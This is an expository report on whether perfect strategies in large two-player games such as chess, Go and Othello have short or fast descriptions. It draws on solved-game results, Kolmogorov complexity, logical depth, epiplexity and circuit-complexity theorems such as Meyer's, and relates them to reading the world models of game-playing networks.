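# Whether perfect play in large games has a short description, and what follows for reading the world models of game-playing networks

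## Perfect play, solved games and what a short description is

Perfect play in a two-player game never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. A child can learn perfect play in tic-tac-toe from a handful of rules. In checkers it takes a computer search combined with a database of trillions of positions, and in chess nobody has it in any form. It is an open question whether games as large as chess have a perfect strategy that is small, quick to use and readable. The question matters beyond game theory because many of the strongest players are now neural networks, and researchers would like to read the knowledge stored in their numerical weights. If perfect play depends on a vast number of unrelated facts, nobody can expect a short account of everything a perfect player knows.

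In the games this report considers, two players take turns, both see the whole position, chance plays no part, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the number of possible positions is finite. Game theorists call these finite games of perfect information. Poker is excluded because players hide their cards, and backgammon because it uses dice.

### Zermelo's theorem and minimax

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved, with chess as his example, that every such game has a definite result under best play. Either one player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw, but the theorem does not establish which is true of chess. Garrido Merchán (2026) states in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* that, by the same theorem, a forcing strategy never needs more moves than the game has positions.

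Minimax finds the result of perfect play by working back from the ends of the game. For example, in a tiny game, White goes left or right, and Black's reply ends the game. After left, Black can choose a win for White or a win for Black. After right, Black can choose a win for White or a draw. Black would choose to win after left and to draw after right, so left loses for White and right draws. White therefore goes right, and the game is a draw.

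Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes the whole procedure as a single rule. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the side of the player about to move. A finished position p has the value V(p) that the rules assign to it. For any other position,

V(p) = the largest value of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m,

where p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss.

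### What it means to solve a game

The map V from positions to results is the value function. A perfect policy is a rule that gives, for each position, one move that keeps the value. When several moves keep it, the rule can give any of them, so a perfect policy may be simpler than the value function.

The value function and a perfect policy can each be computed from the other, with some extra computation. A player with the value function can find a perfect move by trying each legal move and looking up the value of the resulting position. A player with a perfect policy can find a position's value by letting the policy play both sides to the end. In games where positions can recur, moves that preserve a win may never finish the game. A chess player can keep a won position won forever by shuffling pieces, so a usable policy also has to make progress, for instance by shortening the distance to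 checkmate.

A game can be solved with much less than either object. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. The usual example is Hex, a board game in which players race to connect opposite sides. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then adopt that strategy, which is a contradiction. So the first player has a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't identify any of its moves.

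A weak solution is a method for getting the best result from the starting position against any defence. In the toy game above, White's weak solution is a single instruction, "go right". A strong solution gives the value and a perfect move for every legal position, including those that arise only after both sides have blundered. Takizawa's semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly.

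Takizawa measured how much these notions differ in Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. With perfect guidance on which move to try first, a proof of the starting position's value passes through 96,450,672 positions. The rules allow 4,531,985,219,092, about 47,000 times as many. A table that lets a computer play either colour perfectly from the start, whatever the opponent does, needs 342,134,570 entries. The table's size depends on which of several equally good moves the computer prefers, since each choice leads to different positions.

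### Tic-tac-toe in several sizes

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to count completely. Play can reach 5,478 positions, of which 958 are finished games and 4,520 are positions where a player still has to move. Treating rotations and reflections as the same position reduces the 5,478 to 765. Without that reduction, a table of the value function has 5,478 entries and takes about 1,400 bytes at two bits per entry, not counting whatever the computer needs to find the right entry. A table of a perfect policy has 4,520 entries of four bits each, or about 2,300 bytes. A strong solution stored in full contains both tables.

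A weak solution for the first player is far smaller than the full policy, which covers 2,423 positions with the first player to move. It fixes the player's own moves, so only the opponent's replies branch, with eight options at first, then six, four and two. The first player therefore needs an instruction in at most 1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633 situations, and fewer in practice because many of these games end early.

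People do not memorise any of these tables. A well-known list has eight rules, and the player uses the first that applies:

1. Complete a line of three.
2. Block the opponent's line.
3. Make a fork, meaning two threats at once.
4. Prevent the opponent's fork.
5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one the opponent holds.
7. Take any free corner.
8. Take any free side square.

The list is shorter than the tables partly because it leaves some search to the reader. Rule 4 reads like a plain instruction, but a person has to look a couple of moves ahead to apply it correctly. Suppose the opponent holds two opposite corners and the player holds the centre. The player can draw by taking a side square. Taking a third corner looks like a way to break up the fork, but it loses because the opponent must block in the last corner, and that block creates two threats at once.

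Garrido Merchán measured how many exceptions rules of this sort need for perfect play. A language model wrote out the weights of small game-playing networks by reasoning from the rules of each game, without training them. The tic-tac-toe network combined a few tactical conditions with a list of stored exceptions. To play perfectly in every position, it needed 17.7 exceptions per thousand positions, or about 80 across the 4,520 unfinished positions. This is an upper bound, since better-chosen conditions might need fewer.

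### How long is a description?

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, with no limit on running time. This is the standard measure of how far the object can be compressed. A million repetitions of "01" and the first million digits of pi both have very low complexity, because a few lines of code can print either. Most strings can't be compressed much. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The record of a million coin tosses therefore almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

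Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. A more serious limitation is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can prove that an object has a short description by producing one, but we usually cannot prove that none exists.

The length of a description of perfect play depends on what is being described and how quickly the description must give an answer. For Connect Four, "the first player wins" is a complete and correct description of the starting position's value, while a strong solution has to cover four and a half trillion positions. *Compressed Game Solving* (Considine, 2024) covers the two extremes of the tradeoff between space and time. A stored table takes space proportional to the number of positions and answers in constant time. Minimax, given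 the rules, stores almost nothing beyond the number of moves to look ahead, but its running time grows exponentially with that number. Minimax counts as a short description under Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. Time-bounded description length is the length of the shortest program that answers within a stated time, so it rules out minimax when the search takes too long.

In tic-tac-toe, it hardly matters whether we describe perfect play with a program or a table. A minimax program takes several hundred characters, a table of best moves takes a kilobyte or two, and a computer can go through all 255,168 possible games in moments. Connect Four's rules are barely longer, but its table is far larger than its program.

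Zermelo's theorem shows that a perfect strategy exists. A neural network can represent it, because a table with one row per position is itself a crude network. The open question, as Garrido Merchán states it, is how small the network can be.

### Which games have solutions

The table gives the number of positions in six games and the state of each in late 2026.

| Game | Positions | Best solution |
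|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Strong; a draw |
| Connect Four (7×6) | 4.5 × 10^12 | Strong; first player wins |
| Checkers (8×8) | 5 × 10^20 | Weak (2007); a draw |
| Othello (8×8) | about 10^28 | Weak (2023); a draw |
| Chess | about 5 × 10^44 | None; exact tables for up to seven pieces |
| Go (19×19) | about 2 × 10^170 | None; proofs only for small boards |

The weak solutions cover a tiny fraction of the positions in their games. For checkers, Considine lists 3.9 × 10^13 positions solved, fewer than one in ten million.

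In Othello, where players flip each other's discs, the proof in *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) rests on about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. That count omits the roughly 1.5 × 10^18 other positions that a search program called Edax examined to settle them. The finished player still uses Edax for the later part of every game. Takizawa says the result only just qualifies as a weak solution, since Edax needs a great deal of computation in some borderline positions. Delorme (2023), who wrote Edax, looked at Takizawa's changes to the program and approved them in *Othello is solved (weakly)*.

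The Othello player also shows that a weak solution can fall short of perfect play. It never loses from the starting position, but Takizawa does not guarantee that it will win if the opponent blunders into a losing position. It might only draw, whereas a perfect player would win.

Chess and Go are far from solved. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) cites both as games whose positions are hard even to count, although John Tromp finished an exact count for Go in 2016. Computer proofs for Go stop at boards of 30 points, such as 5×6, while the full board has 361. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) found that on boards with at least two rows, the work grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added. They think even 6×6 can't be solved without a qualitative advance.

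Their results also show that the score can depend heavily on the exact rules. Under a simple ban on immediate recapture, with special conventions for longer repetitions, Black wins the 4×7 board by all 28 points. Under positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier arrangement of the whole board, Black wins by 12. Under superko, the same arrangement of stones can also have different values depending on how the game reached it, so the value function needs the game's history as an input, and the 10^170 in the table undercounts its possible inputs.

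### Rules, judgement and search

A strong player, human or machine, may have three distinct parts: a world model, an evaluation and a search procedure. The world model is an internal representation of the state of the game and of how moves change it. The evaluation judges how good a position is, and the search tries out moves and replies before the player chooses. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic chess program as a search function joined to an evaluation function, a design that Alan Turing proposed in the early 1950s and that Deep Blue still used when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The world model in such a program is the ordinary code that tracks the board and generates legal moves.

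Tic-tac-toe shows that a world model, search and judgement are separable. A minimax program has the rules and a search, and judges only finished games. A stored table of values contains only judgements, and doesn't represent lines of three or even the fact that players take turns. Someone who has just read the rules has a complete world model but no idea how to play well. The length of a world model therefore doesn't determine the length of a value function. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, however long the shortest usable description of which positions are won may be.

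In Deep Blue, all three parts were code that its programmers could read. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, kept the rules and the search in code but used trained networks for judgement. Its successor MuZero, published in 2020, also learned its own model of how moves change the game, which left the search as the only part written by hand.

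## The short program that plays perfectly but runs too long

### All of chess in a few thousand characters

Given enough time, a very short program could print the value of every chess position. It needs only the rules and minimax, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) estimates that the rules take a few hundred bytes. Because chess positions can recur, a plain minimax search might follow a repeating line forever, so the programmer can cap the look-ahead and count any line that reaches the cap as a draw. Zermelo's bound on the length of a forced win makes a cap of 10^50 moves safe, and that number takes only a few characters to write. The fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, would add a counter to each position.

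Existing chess programs give an idea of how long such a program would be. OSSBlog's *Chess in a Few Bytes* lists Micro-Max, a chess player in 133 lines of C, and a cut-down version that follows the full rules in 1,433 characters, or about 11,500 bits at eight bits a character. Micro-Max doesn't play perfectly because it stops its search early and estimates the rest. A perfect version would drop the estimates, search to the cap and loop through every legal position, which takes little code. The Kolmogorov complexity of the complete table of chess values is therefore at most a few tens of thousands of bits, while storing the table outright at two bits per position would take 10^45 bits.

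Nobody can run such a program to the end. *CSE 472/572, Spring 2002*, a set of University at Buffalo course notes, puts the size of the look-ahead tree at 10^125, which would take a computer 10^108 years to search at a billion positions a second. A program that stored every value it worked out would avoid repeating calculations, but at the same speed, a single pass through the 5 × 10^44 positions would still take about 10^28 years.

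The argument needs a qualification when the table lists moves instead of values, because many positions have several perfect moves. If the program always picks the first perfect move in alphabetical order, the table of moves is about as compressible as the table of values. If the perfect moves are chosen at random, any program that prints the table must also contain those choices. A choice between two moves takes one bit to record, and a choice among eight takes three. If a tenth of all positions offer a choice, then almost certainly no program much shorter than 5 × 10^43 bits can print the randomly chosen table. Both tables give perfect play, so a perfect policy can be incompressible for a reason unrelated to how hard chess is.

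The short description of the values is genuine, but the same reasoning works for every game with short rules. Kolmogorov complexity obeys

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

which means that running a program f on an object x adds at most the length of f and a constant c. If x is the rules of a game and f is minimax, the perfect strategy always comes out simple. That holds for tic-tac-toe and full-board Go alike. Low Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't tell us which games have a strategy that a person, or a fast program, could use.

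### Understanding the program and understanding its play

One argument in interpretability, the study of how to read the workings of trained networks, starts from this same program. Almost anyone can understand minimax from a one-paragraph explanation, yet the program would never lose a position it could draw, even against an opponent who understood every line of it. This can be explained by the program's vastly greater computing power, but the argument also points out that the opponent would have to hold the program's giant tree of positions in their head to understand its play. A person can know a rule completely and still be surprised by what it produces in a particular case. By analogy, researchers might one day separate a network's weights into comprehensible parts and still be unable to see why its moves work.

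The distinction is sound, but requiring the whole tree is too strict. Nobody has memorised the products of all the roughly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, yet we say that a child who has learned long multiplication understands it, because the child can work out any of these products in a few minutes. So a huge number of cases doesn't by itself prevent understanding. The trouble with minimax is that each answer takes too long to compute. Someone who has read the program can predict that it will never throw away a won position, but usually can't predict its next move in the middle of a game.

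### Charging for time

Allender's *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* lists several measures that take running time into account. In the formulas below, U is a fixed general-purpose computer, d is a program, |d| is its length in bits, and x is the string the program has to produce.

K^t(x) = min { |d| : U(d) = x within t(|x|) steps }

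Kt(x) = min { |d| + log t : U(d) = x within t steps }

KT(x) = min { |d| + t : U(d, i) = the i-th bit of x within t steps, for every i }

The first measure, K^t, fixes a time limit in advance and counts only the program's length. Allender recounts that Kolmogorov's original 1965 paper contained a version of it. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin developed the second, Kt, in the early 1970s. It has no time limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The logarithm makes sense if we search for x by running all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. Such a search finds x after about 2^Kt(x) steps, so adding one bit to the program lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time.

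The chess table is still simple by both of these measures. It is 10^45 bits long, so a limit of t(n) = n² allows 10^90 steps. A program that stores values while working backwards from checkmates would finish well within that. Under Levin's measure, even a search of 10^125 steps adds only about 415 bits to the program's length.

They are lenient because they measure the work of printing the whole table, and any program that prints 10^45 bits needs at least 10^45 steps. A player needs only one answer at a time. The third measure, KT, fits this better because the program must produce any requested entry, and its full running time is added to its length. Under KT, a stored table contributes about 10^45 in length, and minimax contributes at least as much in time for hard positions. It is not known whether some program between these extremes has a far smaller total. Allender notes that KT is also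 close to ordinary circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute the table, whereas K^t does not appear to be.

Somebody could have a perfect endgame table and still have no practical way to find out whether a small program reproduces it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys research on how hard it is to recognise that an object has a short, fast description. One standard problem in this field is to decide, from the full table of a function, whether a circuit of a given size computes it. According to Allender, researchers widely assume that this problem has no efficient solution.

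### Logical depth

Charles Bennett proposed measuring a program's running time instead of its length. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. A million coin tosses are shallow, because a program that lists them is fast and almost certainly can't be compressed much. A million zeros are also shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. An object is deep if its short programs are slow and its fast programs are longer than they need to be. Bennett treats the extra length as unexplained coincidence, so anyone who claims that the object arose quickly has to assume at least s bits of coincidence.

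Chess endgame tables are a natural candidate for data that a short program can produce only after a long run. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the tables for up to seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes but follow from rules that fit on a postcard. Regan considers the digits of pi easy by comparison, and suggests that the tables may be "the deepest message we have ever computed".

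Some of the effort of computing these tables comes from their length, since any program that prints 140 terabytes needs about 10^15 steps. An excerpt shows the depth more clearly because it is short. The values of a million seven-piece positions, picked by a simple rule, fit in 250 kilobytes, but to get them exactly, today's methods must search the positions or build large parts of the table. Bennett notes more generally that a small fragment can carry evidence of the depth of the whole.

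Nobody has proved that the tables are deep in this sense. They seem deep because the known methods of computing them are slow, and a short, fast rule for seven-piece endings would show that they are much shallower. Bennett acknowledges that we lack good lower bounds on depth. Nobody can point to a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses, because we don't know whether every problem solvable in polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial time.

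Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process with random steps can do so only with low probability (the "slow growth law"). The rules of chess are shallow, so if perfect play is deep, no quick training procedure can reliably produce it from the rules alone.

### Epiplexity

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its training program is short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity, like the perfect table. Finzi and colleagues think it would be absurd to conclude from this that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

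The measure builds on the two-part code, which describes data by first writing down a model and then writing down whatever the model failed to predict. The total length is

L(x) = min over models H of [ L(H) − log P(x | H) ],

where L(H) is the length of the model in bits. The second term is the cost of the data once the model is known. Data to which the model gave a probability of one eighth cost three bits, and data that it predicted with certainty cost nothing.

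Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. They allow only programs that can, within that limit, compute the probability of any given string and also generate samples. Let P* be the allowed program with the smallest value of |P| + E[log 1/P(X)], where X is the random data and E is the average over it. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either.

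The definition uses random data rather than single strings because a simpler approach to single strings fails. An older measure called sophistication also separates the structure in a string from its randomness, but without a time limit. Simply adding a time limit to its definition lets a short interpreter with a timer serve as the "model" of every string, with the rest of the program counted as data, so every string appears to have almost no structure.

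Pseudorandom generators show how epiplexity differs from time-bounded program length. A generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Each output has a short, fast program, which is the generator with its seed. Yet Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers the outputs have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. If a perfect chess table broke its ties with such a generator, it would have a short program, but a reader without the seed would find no pattern in the tie-breaking choices.

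The same definitions apply to predicting a chess position's value. With unlimited time, the best model is minimax, which has a short program and leaves no uncertainty. With one second per position, the best model might be much longer, containing knowledge about pawn structures and king safety. Or it might be fairly short and leave many results looking random. A time limit can therefore increase the epiplexity, the entropy, or both.

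The best two-part code doesn't have to play perfectly either. Its model includes an exception, like those stored in Garrido Merchán's tic-tac-toe network, only if the exception saves more bits on the data than it takes to write down. An exception that rarely comes up may not save enough bits to be included, but perfect play still needs it.

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area under the training loss curve above its final level. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode each new example using the network's predictions, so a long, large decline suggests that the network has learned a lot. This estimate is heuristic, partly because it relies on an identity that can fail under time limits. A second method trains a student network on samples from a teacher and counts the bits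 needed to specify those samples. This method gives an actual program with a known running time. The first estimate is usually several times larger than the second, but the two correlate well.

### A description that grows and then shrinks

The clearest experiment in the paper uses cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify the rule. Under rule 54, for example, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells are 001, 010, 100 or 101, and 0 otherwise.

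Finzi and colleagues first trained language-model networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, under three rules of equal length. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, and the networks learned it quickly, with low epiplexity and low entropy. Rule 30's output looked like noise, with maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity, as the networks kept improving with more computation. A rule's length is evidently a poor guide to how much there is to learn about its consequences.

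They then ran rule 54 for 64 updates and compared two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly. The other wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all, so it could simulate the process in stages. At low computing budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description. As its budget grew, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity fell abruptly.

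Finzi and colleagues explain the rise by gliders, patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network without enough compute to simulate every update can still predict well if it knows many types of glider and what happens when they meet. Once it has enough compute to simulate every update, it needs only the eight-bit rule and a loop. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured description lengths, and Finzi and colleagues inferred the gliders from those. The detour through intermediate rows also has a drawback, since versions with two, four or eight stages never beat the direct network.

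### From automata to AlphaZero

An appendix to the paper applies the idea to chess, where full search replaces step-by-step simulation. A short minimax program can play optimally if given enough computation, whereas AlphaZero, which uses a moderate amount, needs a network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that the self-play computation produced the information in that network, even though the rules and the training method are both short. In the automaton experiment, the researchers had enough computation to reach the point where the description shrank, but reaching it in chess would take far more than is available.

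The paper uses the comparison as an illustration and does not measure the epiplexity of perfect chess. AlphaZero also relies on search, not just its network, and its play is imperfect, so the paper is comparing a perfect player that takes too long to finish with a strong one that makes mistakes. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how long a description must be. The paper warns that storing weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them, and a much smaller network might play equally well.

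The paper's chess measurements use ordinary games from Lichess. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the board first. Working out the board from the moves is mechanical, while recovering the moves from the board takes inference. At larger budgets, the board-first data had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, but at small budgets the difference disappeared. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups of networks did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first group was better at judging how far ahead a side was. Finzi and colleagues take this as support for their view that the harder format leads a network to build a richer representation of the board. The result concerns predicting human games, a task in which a network can benefit from knowledge of the board without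 having to find perfect moves.

Their main theorem on how large epiplexity can get is much weaker than you might expect from the experiments. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and which modern cryptography depends on. If they do, there are random variables on n bits whose epiplexity for polynomial-time observers grows at least in proportion to log n. For n = 10^45, log n is only about 150, far smaller than AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters.

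The proof uses data generated with a secret key. Each sample pairs a random input with the output of a keyed function, so a program that contains the key can predict the output perfectly, while to an efficient program without the key the outputs are close to noise. There are few short programs, and each can do well for only a tiny fraction of the keys. For some key, then, no short program does well, and the best program for that key's data must be longer. The proof doesn't identify the key, and its lower bound on program length is only logarithmic.

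This proof doesn't apply to the value function of chess, which has no secret key and comes from one fixed set of rules. Finzi and colleagues also cite a theorem that perfect play in generalised chess takes exponential time, but the theorem is about how the time increases as the board grows, so it leaves open whether the 8×8 game has a small program that plays perfectly and answers quickly.

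## What complexity theory proves about compact perfect strategies

### Why theorists enlarge the board

Complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. Ordinary chess is easy by this measure because its board is fixed at 8×8, so a program could contain the full table of values. Theorists therefore study chess on an n by n board, where each side still has one king but the number of other pieces can grow with n. They ask how long a program needs to tell whether White can force a win from a given position.

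P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve when the limit on the number of steps is 2 to the power of a polynomial. A problem is complete for a class, and therefore as hard as anything in it, if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in the class into it.

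Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that n×n chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the simple ko rule that bans immediate recapture, and for checkers in 1984. Lichtenstein and Sipser had shown in 1980 that Go is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE. The Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants* puts Othello a class below chess and checkers. Shigeki Iwata and Takumi Kasai proved in 1994 that Othello is PSPACE-complete, and Stefan Reisch proved the same for Hex in 1981.

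This hardness is unconditional for chess, checkers and Go. The time hierarchy theorem of the 1960s shows that exponential-time programs can solve problems that polynomial-time programs cannot, so no polynomial-time program can find the value of every position in these games. For Hex and Othello, the same conclusion depends on P and PSPACE being different, which nobody has proved.

The proofs build positions that encode another hard game, often one where two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. These positions look nothing like those in human games. The theorems also concern arbitrary positions, not the start of the game. In Hex, a strategy-stealing argument shows that the first player wins from the empty board at every size, yet deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete.

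The two groups of games differ in how long play can last. Every move in Hex fills a cell, so a game ends within n² moves, and Othello is similar apart from passes. A program can search such a game in polynomial memory by exploring one line at a time and storing only that line. In chess the pieces can move back and forth, and Considine notes that the number of moves in a forced win may be exponential in the number of symbols needed to write down the position. The result for chess therefore assumes there is no fifty-move rule. James Storer showed in 1983 that the problem drops to PSPACE-complete if White has to win within a polynomial number of moves.

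The number of possible moves doesn't explain the hardness. Fraenkel later pointed out that moderately sized games of Nim have more moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. He is also willing to call a strategy good even if the game takes exponentially long to play, since it is long computation that we dislike.

### From running time to circuit size

The theorem about chess concerns a single program that must handle every board size. It leaves open whether each board size has its own small perfect player, which might take exponentially long to find but would then answer quickly. Theorists study this possibility with circuits, which are networks of logic gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Since a circuit accepts inputs of only one length, a game needs a family of circuits, one for each board size. Bun (2023, *Lecture Notes 13*)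 calls this the key conceptual difference between circuits and ordinary programs, which use the same algorithm for inputs of every length. The class P/poly contains the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits whose size stays below a fixed power of the input length.

A problem can be in P/poly even if nobody can find its circuits. P/poly even contains problems that no program can solve. For example, if the answer depends only on the length of the input, the circuit for each length only has to store one bit, even if no algorithm can compute that bit. Ignoring the difficulty of finding the circuits suits the question of compact perfect play, because a network only has to be trained once. A network with limited-precision weights can be converted into a circuit that isn't much larger, so a game with no small perfect circuit has no small perfect network either.

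*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) restates the known result that circuits with on the order of T log T gates can imitate any program that runs for T steps. So if perfect play in a game needs huge circuits, it also needs slow programs. But a game that needs slow programs can still have small circuits, so we can't infer how large the circuits for generalised chess must be from its exponential running time.

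*Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (Ren and Williams, 2026) starts from a counting argument that Claude Shannon published in 1949. There are far more functions than small circuits, so a randomly chosen function of m bits almost certainly needs on the order of 2^m/m gates. The argument doesn't prove that any particular function is hard, and the value function of a game is far from random.

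For specific functions, the proven bounds are far smaller. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, report that the best lower bound for a function in P is about 3.5 gates per input bit. Encoding a chess position takes about 260 bits, so a bound of that strength would be roughly 900 gates.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof of a stronger lower bound for a function that checks whether all the entries in a list are different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. The bound was an intermediate step in a long AI-written proof about matrix multiplication. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Ryan Williams and Or Zamir, who work outside the company, recognized its significance.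 Since the early 1970s, theorists had wanted a bound that grows faster than the input length. But this one exceeds the input length only by a factor of (log n)^a, and proving that a game lies outside P/poly would require a bound that outgrows every polynomial.

Bounds that strong have been proved only for larger classes. Ren and Williams cite a 1998 result that some functions in exponential-time Merlin–Arthur have no polynomial-size circuits. In this class, a program with exponential time and random coin tosses checks a proof supplied by an all-powerful prover. It is still unknown whether the same holds for plain EXPTIME, and therefore for generalised chess.

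Another recent breakthrough does not help answer the question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. Chukhin and colleagues had shown that either a version of this conjecture is true, or some problems that take exponential time with guessing need ordinary circuits of nearly the maximum size. Since the conjecture is true, their theorem no longer gives any information about ordinary circuits.

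### Meyer's theorem

Theorists have not been able to prove directly that hard games need large circuits, but they have shown that small circuits would have consequences they find very hard to believe. *Relations and Equivalences Between Circuit Lower Bounds and Karp-Lipton Theorems* describes the general pattern, which is that if a class of problems has small circuits, then classes that look different are the same. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published the first results of this kind in 1980, including one that they credited to Albert Meyer.

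Meyer's theorem involves the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes built from the phrases "there is" and "for every". At the first level is NP, whose problems have the form "there is a y that passes a quick check". A sudoku is an example, since a filled-in grid is easy to check. Problems at the second level, written Σ₂ᵖ, have the form "there is a y such that for every z, a quick check succeeds". Each further alternation adds a level. The whole ladder lies inside PSPACE, where the number of alternations can grow with the input:

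P ⊆ NP ⊆ Σ₂ᵖ ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME.

Most theorists believe that these five classes are all different. It has been proved that P differs from EXPTIME, so at least one of the four steps from P to EXPTIME must separate two different classes.

By Meyer's theorem, if every problem in EXPTIME has polynomial-size circuits, then EXPTIME = Σ₂ᵖ. The proof starts from a table recording an entire exponentially long computation, with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on three neighbouring entries in the row above. The table has exponentially many entries, but an exponential-time program can compute any one of them, so by assumption a polynomial-size circuit can too.

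That makes a short test possible, as Ren and Williams explain. The test is to guess a small circuit that is supposed to give every entry of the table, and then check that the top row matches the input, that every later entry follows from the three above it, and that the last row contains the answer "yes". Each check is quick. The whole test has the form "there is a circuit such that for every entry, the check succeeds", which is the form of a problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

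Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, so if every n×n board had a small circuit that judged its positions perfectly, every problem in EXPTIME would have small circuits too. EXPTIME would then be contained in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

The theorem also implies that if P = NP, generalised chess has no small value circuits. Such circuits would put EXPTIME in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, every level of that hierarchy equals P, so EXPTIME would equal P, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. A proof that generalised chess does have small value circuits would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. Lipton (2017) applies this argument to a wide range of time bounds.

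### The same argument for policies

Meyer's theorem is about circuits that output answers, such as the value of a position, but a player needs only good moves. The version for policies is not a standard named theorem, but it follows from the hardness results in a few steps.

Suppose that in Hex, for some fixed k, every position that White can win on an n×n board has a policy circuit of at most n^k gates that wins from there. Then the following procedure determines whether White can win from a position p.

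1. Guess a circuit C with at most n^k gates.
2. Consider every sequence r of replies that Black might make. A game has at most n² moves, so each sequence is short enough to write down.
3. Play the game out from p, taking White's moves from C and Black's from r, and see who wins. This takes polynomial time.

In symbols,

White wins from p ⟺ there is a C such that for every r, C beats r from p.

The guess can't produce a false "yes", because a circuit that beats every sequence of replies is a winning strategy. The right-hand side is a Σ₂ᵖ problem. Because Hex is PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE would then be in Σ₂ᵖ, and the two classes would be equal. The same holds for Othello.

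Without a policy circuit, the statement that White wins has the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that for every reply …", with up to n² alternations. If a small circuit can compute White's moves, a single guess of that circuit at the start replaces all of White's choices, and one "for every" covers all of Black's.

The derivation only needs each won position to have its own small weak solution. The procedure guesses the circuit after seeing the position, so the circuit can be specific to p and useless everywhere else. Therefore, if PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ are different, then for every k, Hex has won positions from which no circuit of n^k gates can guide White to victory, not even one designed for that position alone.

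Generalised chess needs a different check, because Black's replies may form a sequence too long to write down. A program can go through all circuits of the allowed size one at a time, reusing the same memory. For each circuit, it checks whether Black has a defence that avoids losing. It guesses Black's replies one at a time, storing only the current position and a count of the moves. If the count exceeds the number of possible positions, some position must have occurred twice. The circuit always plays the same move in the same position, so Black can repeat the loop forever and never lose. The count can be exponentially large, but it has only polynomially many digits.

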